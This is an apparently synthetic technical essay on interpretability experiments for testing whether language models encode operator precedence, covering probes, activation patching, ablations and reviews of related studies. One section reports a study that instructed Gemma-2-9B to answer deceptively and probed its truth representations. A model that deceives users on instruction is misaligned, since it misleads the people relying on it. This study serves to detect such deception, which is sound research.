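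| Answer | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|
| 35 | The order "left operation first", with the recipient's own numbers |
| 23 | Nothing that the model uses for the order |
| 56 | The source's final answer |
| 40 | The source's intermediate result, 8, which the model multiplied by 5 |
| 50, 25 or 49 | The order together with one of the source's operands |

Only an answer of 35 counts as a success. Neither the source run nor the normal recipient run produces 35, so the model has to combine the source's order of operations with the recipient's numbers to produce it.

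The "=" position is the natural place to start, and patching there at either end of the network checks the code. Before attention in layer 0, the vector at "=" is the same in both prompts, so patching it must leave the answer at 23. After the last layer, patching the whole vector must change the answer to 56. If the model represents the order of operations separately, patching the right subspace should give 35 in some of the layers in between.

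To find that subspace without selecting for the answer, the experimenter can take the difference between the vectors for (a + b) × c and a + (b × c) and average it over many sets of digits. This average might just reflect the size of the answer, because doing the left operation first gives a result that is larger by $a(c - 1)$. The other two bracketed templates correct for this, because their left-first expression, (a × b) + c, is smaller than a × (b + c) by $c(a - 1)$. If $a$ and $c$ range independently over the same digits, the two differences in size cancel exactly on average. The fit should not use the digits that appear in the test expressions.

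The experimenter can get the reference that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend by patching the whole vector from a source with the same digits, (3 + 4) × 5. This shows how far that position can move the answer from 23 towards 35. If patching a subspace moves the answer further, that effect needs explaining. A source that does the right-hand operation first, 6 + (2 × 7), should leave the answer at 23. The experimenter should also patch in the reverse direction, from 3 + 4 × 5 into (6 + 2) × 7, which should change 56 to 20. The two effects may differ in size. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) explains that the two directions measure different causal quantities, because the patched vector interacts with the parts of the run that the experimenter leaves unchanged.

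Even if the answer is 35, the subspace may contain only the position of the brackets, from which later layers work out the order. An unbracketed source can test this. In 6 × 2 + 7, the left operation comes first because of precedence. If the subspace holds evaluation order independently of brackets, patching it from this source into 3 + 4 × 5 should again give 35. If it holds the operators, the answer should be 17, the value of 3 × 4 + 5.

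None of these sources changes the ranking of the operators, since × outranks + in all of them. A subspace that held only the ranking would be the same in the source and the recipient, and patching it would leave 23. To test for rank, the source prompt has to state a different rule, such as "addition comes before multiplication", and the model has to follow it. Different recipients then distinguish a change of rank from a change of order:

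| Recipient | No patch | Patch carries "left operation first" | Patch carries "+ outranks ×" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 × 5 | 23 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 × 4 + 5 | 17 | 17 | 27 |
| 3 + (4 × 5) | 23 | 35 | 23 |

If no subspace patch changes the answer, the whole-vector patch from (3 + 4) × 5 helps explain why. If that patch also fails at "=" until the layers where the answer has formed, the model may be determining the order of operations at other positions, and the experimenter should patch several positions together. If the whole-vector patch gives 35 at earlier layers but no subspace transfers the order to new numbers, the model may not store the order separately from the numbers.

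## Models that encode structure they do not use

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. This is hard to show for arithmetic in Llama, because nobody knows in advance which quantities the model needs to compute 23. It is easier to show with strings of brackets such as ([{}]). Every closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so an experimenter can work out exactly what a model needs at each position. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on such strings and compared what probes could decode with what the models relied on.

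### A test with balanced brackets

They tracked three quantities. Depth is the number of open brackets. After each token of ([{}]), the depth is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it determines which type of bracket can close next.

The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. The basic strings used 20 types of bracket and went up to 10 levels deep, and four harder sets went up to 40 types and 18 levels. The score was how often a model chose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier. Models on the basic strings scored between 98.2% and 100%, and those on the harder sets scored above 99.8%.

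A probe on the residual stream identified the top of the stack every time. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depths, and the distance probe's had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distances. The distance predictions tended to rise and fall with the true values but got their size wrong. Their $R^2$ was −0.17, which is worse than guessing the average every time, so distance was barely decodable.

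To test whether the models needed depth and distance, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the residual stream:

$$h' = h - U U^{\top} h$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the part of the vector the probe reads. Removing the depth directions didn't lower the accuracy of the harder models at all. For distance, they compared the probe's directions with equally many random ones in a basic model with 64-dimensional vectors:

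| Directions removed | Change in accuracy, distance directions | Change in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing 16 or more directions takes out at least a quarter of the vector, so the damage is no longer strong evidence about distance in particular.

Attention gave a very different result. At a closing bracket, the head in layer 1 (the second layer) puts at least about 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection lowered accuracy by 0.967 on average in the harder models, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. With 20, 30 and 40 types of bracket, the blocked models chose correctly about 4.6%, 3.3% and 2.5% of the time, close to the 5%, 3.3% and 2.5% expected from random guessing.

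Sharma and colleagues located the same step with activation patching. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then copied vectors from the original run into the changed run at the closing position. Copying them just before attention in layer 1 repaired no cases, while copying them just after it repaired every case. They point out that the architecture guarantees the perfect repair, because no later step brings in information from other positions. The failure of the earlier copying is the informative result, because it shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached the closing position.

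### Why removing depth had no effect

The depth result is less surprising given that the score measures only the choice between a round and a square bracket. Knowing that three brackets are open doesn't help a model make that choice. Depth does matter for other predictions in this language, because a string can end only at depth 0 and must close a bracket at the maximum depth. The models might use depth there. A precedence test has the same weakness if it scores an intervention on expressions such as 3 × 4 + 5, where working from left to right without precedence also gives 17.

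But when Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys in layer 1, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that attention probably does use the geometry that the probes decode. They don't report the same test with random directions, so removing any 8 dimensions from a small vector may have caused some of the fall.

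The two results are compatible if the ablation came after the model had used the directions. The probes read the output of the last layer. If the residual-stream ablation also acted there, it removed the directions after every attention layer had already run. An ablation has to come before the step that might use the information, or it will show no effect even if the model does use it.

### Subject–verb agreement, and the limits of both tasks

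The same team trained this architecture on template sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject despite up to three distracting phrases, as in "the key to the cabinets". Accuracy was at least 99.2% across four training runs. A probe decoded whether the subject was singular or plural with at least 99% accuracy, even on sentences unlike its training data. Blocking the connection from the verb position to the subject in layer 1 reduced three of the four models to chance. The fourth did part of this work in layer 0, and it failed when the experimenters blocked the connection in both layers. One of the bracket models had also specialised layer 0 instead of layer 1. Models with the same design can therefore do the same job in different layers, so findings about layer 0 of Llama 3.2-3B may not hold for other models.

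The replication gives weaker evidence that models encode information they do not use. A probe for the number of distracting phrases worked on familiar sentences but could not decode the number from new ones, with an $R^2$ of −12.3. The replication also includes no intervention on this number to test whether the model uses it.

In both tasks, the answer depends on finding one earlier token, and the model has only two attention heads. Sharma and colleagues expect that the gap between decoding and use might be smaller for tasks that combine several values, as arithmetic does. The answer to 3 + 4 × 5 depends on all five symbols, so no single connection is equivalent to the one that leads to the matching bracket. Blocking attention from "=" to × would hide the multiplication itself as well as its precedence.

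A closer equivalent is to block attention from both the × and the 4 to the +, so that the 4 can't pass on information about the +. If the answer then changed from 23 to 35, that would mean the model normally relies on the blocked connections to compare the operators. An unchanged 23 would be inconclusive, because the model could still compare the operators at the "=" position, which can attend to all the numbers and operators.

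### Counting objects in images

In the bracket study, information was decodable but apparently unused at one point in the model. A model can also use information at a point where it is not decodable. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid. Such a model cuts the image into square patches and keeps a vector for each, plus one extra vector, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. The model counted perfectly on both training and test images.

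The researchers patched vectors between pairs of images that differed only in the number of shapes, and trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

| Vector | Layers | Can a probe decode the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object patch | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS token | Middle | Yes, above 90% | No |
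| CLS token | Final | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the strangest. One image contained shapes A and B, and another contained only A. Copying the middle-layer vector at A from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the second image already contained A. The vector must hold some information about the rest of the image. That information isn't an accurate count, because in a similar test with three shapes, copying the vector at the one shared shape raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

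The probes were trained on about 750 images, with ten classes and 768 numbers per vector, so too little data may partly explain their weak results in the middle layers. In the final layers, the vectors at the object patches have no effect because the model computes its answer from the CLS token, and attention no longer moves information there.

The same is true of operator tokens in Llama, which produces its answer at "=". For example, Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced version of Llama-3-8B moves no information between the tokens of a sum after layer 16. A probe at × in layer 25 of such a model could therefore decode evaluation order perfectly from information that does not affect the answer.

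Probe accuracy can't identify the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the full vector performed at ceiling in every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, while intervening along one direction had its largest effect in layer 5.

### A truth probe broken into features

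Even when a probe finds a direction that matters, its weights can be a poor guide to what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and read the vector at the last token in layer 20. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rewrite vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, split each vector into features:

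$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

One way to find the features behind the probe is to rank them by their alignment with it, $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. This ignores how active each feature is, $f_i$, so it can rank rarely active features highly. Tiwari and colleagues compared this ranking with several others by removing 16 features at a time and counting how often the answer switched between "True" and "False".

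| Features removed | Answers that switched | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Ranked highly by both alignment and the model's gradient | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Ranked highest by the model's gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model always answered "True" or "False", so the switches don't reflect garbled output. The size of the change doesn't explain the pattern either, since removing the best-aligned features shortened the vector more than twice as much as removing the second group did.

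Removing the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects behaviour and this is not a case of a probe finding unused information. However, the features most closely aligned with the direction do not necessarily carry that effect. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, and most answers stayed the same under every intervention.

Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic-regression truth probe out of their main analysis because its weights depended too much on how strongly they penalised large ones. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely. The overlap between the unpenalised probe and the most heavily penalised one was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical sets. This matters for precedence because Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also used logistic regression, and probes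 on operator tokens are prone to the same problem because these tokens have few distinct vectors. Two equally accurate probes could then lead to different interventions and different conclusions about what the model uses.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic in language models may not depend on one thing, such as a direction or a connection, although all these tests assume that it does. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B and three other models, they found that about 200 MLP neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most answers to two-operand prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern. For example, one is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of those numbers.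 The right answer gets the highest logit because many such neurons raise it at once.

The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern from a list they wrote by hand. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that fit its pattern by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, because other types still supported the answer. Removing neurons of several types whose patterns fit the same sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't fit.

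A few rough patterns can together identify an exact number. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, split the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into thousands of simpler units and found three that fetch the first operand in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

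Later work suggests that these heuristics are partly organized by digit position. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such patches produced exactly the predicted number in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Some heuristic neurons may belong to these groups. A neuron for even results, for instance, would fit in the units group. But Baeumel and colleagues base that suggestion on a small inspection of individual neurons.

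*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models, including the base version of Llama 3.2-3B, use the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems. It found a core of shared neurons. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activity from the first format to the second corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

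The repair is weaker evidence of a shared method than it seems. Both prompts have the same answer, and the copied neurons lie in the layers where that answer becomes decodable, so the patch may simply copy the answer. The patterns also matched only loosely, as 30.6% of shared neurons fell into the same categories in all three formats. Llama 3.2-3B got 90.3% of multiplications right in code but only 65.0% in symbols, so writing 3 + 4 × 5 as code might reduce the arithmetic errors that obscure a precedence test.

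### A general rule or a set of habits

The heuristics studies used one operator at a time, so they cover how a model calculates but not how it decides which operation to do first. A model could apply a general precedence rule to choose the order and then rely on heuristics for each operation. Or it could have separate neurons for each kind of expression, such as one that favours answers in the twenties when a small number comes before a product of about 20. Either model would answer 23 when given 3 + 4 × 5.

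In the second case, the model would follow the convention without representing precedence as such. No single direction would encode the ranking, and removing any one neuron would have little effect. "Using the rule" would then describe the combined behaviour of many parts, and the useful test would be how far that behaviour extends beyond familiar expressions.

The Llama precedence study's dataset is poorly balanced for answering it. Its 945 prompts that test precedence divide as follows:

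| Operators, in order | Prompts |
|---|---|
| + then × | 648 |
| + then ÷ | 126 |
| − then ÷ | 116 |
| − then × | 55 |

A model whose only rule is to multiply first when × follows + could pass 69% of the test items. Measuring accuracy separately for each pair of operators would reveal this.

Interventions can test the same distinction inside the model. The experimenter finds a direction or a set of neurons that, when changed, shifts the model's answer to 3 + 4 × 5 from 23 to 35, then applies the same change to 9 − 6 ÷ 3. The answer should change from 7 to 1 if the model uses a general rule, and stay at 7 or become an unrelated number if it has separate habits. An intermediate result, in which the change carries over from + and × to − and × but not to division, would suggest a habit tied to multiplication.

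Because heuristics overlap, the experimenter should remove them in groups and measure the difference between the logits for 23 and 35, which can shift long before the answer changes.

### Combining the two kinds of result at operator tokens

A probe and an intervention support each other only if they concern the same information in the same vectors. In the Llama precedence study they don't quite meet. The probe learned a direction for evaluation order, but the partial embedding swap chose coordinates by their effect on the answer, so nobody tested the probe's own direction. A direct test would reflect each operator's vector across the probe's boundary:

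$$h' = h - \frac{2\,(w \cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The reflection reverses the sign of $w \cdot h + b$, so a vector that the probe labelled "first" is now labelled "second" by the same margin. In 3 + 4 × 5, the experimenter has to reflect the vectors for both operators, because reflecting only the one for + would leave both operators labelled "first".

Before attention in layer 0, the vectors hold only the operators' identities, and after the last layer, no change at × can affect the answer. The results at these two points are therefore known before running the model, and only tests at the layers in between are informative.

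In the table below, a probe succeeds only if it has high accuracy on the study's six templates and also predicts the order when the prompt reverses the usual ranking. The second condition is needed because simple cues also achieve high accuracy on the templates. If the probe fails, the experimenter should copy the whole vectors at both operators from (3 + 4) × 5 instead of reflecting the probe's direction.

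| Probe | Answer to 3 + 4 × 5 after the change | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 35, with matching changes for new numbers and operators | The model uses evaluation order stored at the operators |
| Succeeds | 35, but no matching changes elsewhere | The direction may favour a particular answer, or belong to a habit for one kind of expression |
| Succeeds | 23 | The order is present but inert at this layer, or another position holds a copy |
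| Succeeds | 17 or 27 | The change also altered which operations the model performs |
| Fails | 35 | The vectors affect the order, perhaps only by recording brackets, or they store it in a form that a linear probe can't read |
| Fails | 23 | There is no sign of evaluation order at this position and layer |
| Either | Any other number | The change damaged the calculation |

A false negative is most likely in the third row. Before concluding that the model ignores the information, the experimenter should repeat the change in earlier layers and then at the operators and "=" together. If the answer changes only when "=" is included, the model had probably already copied the relevant information to "=".
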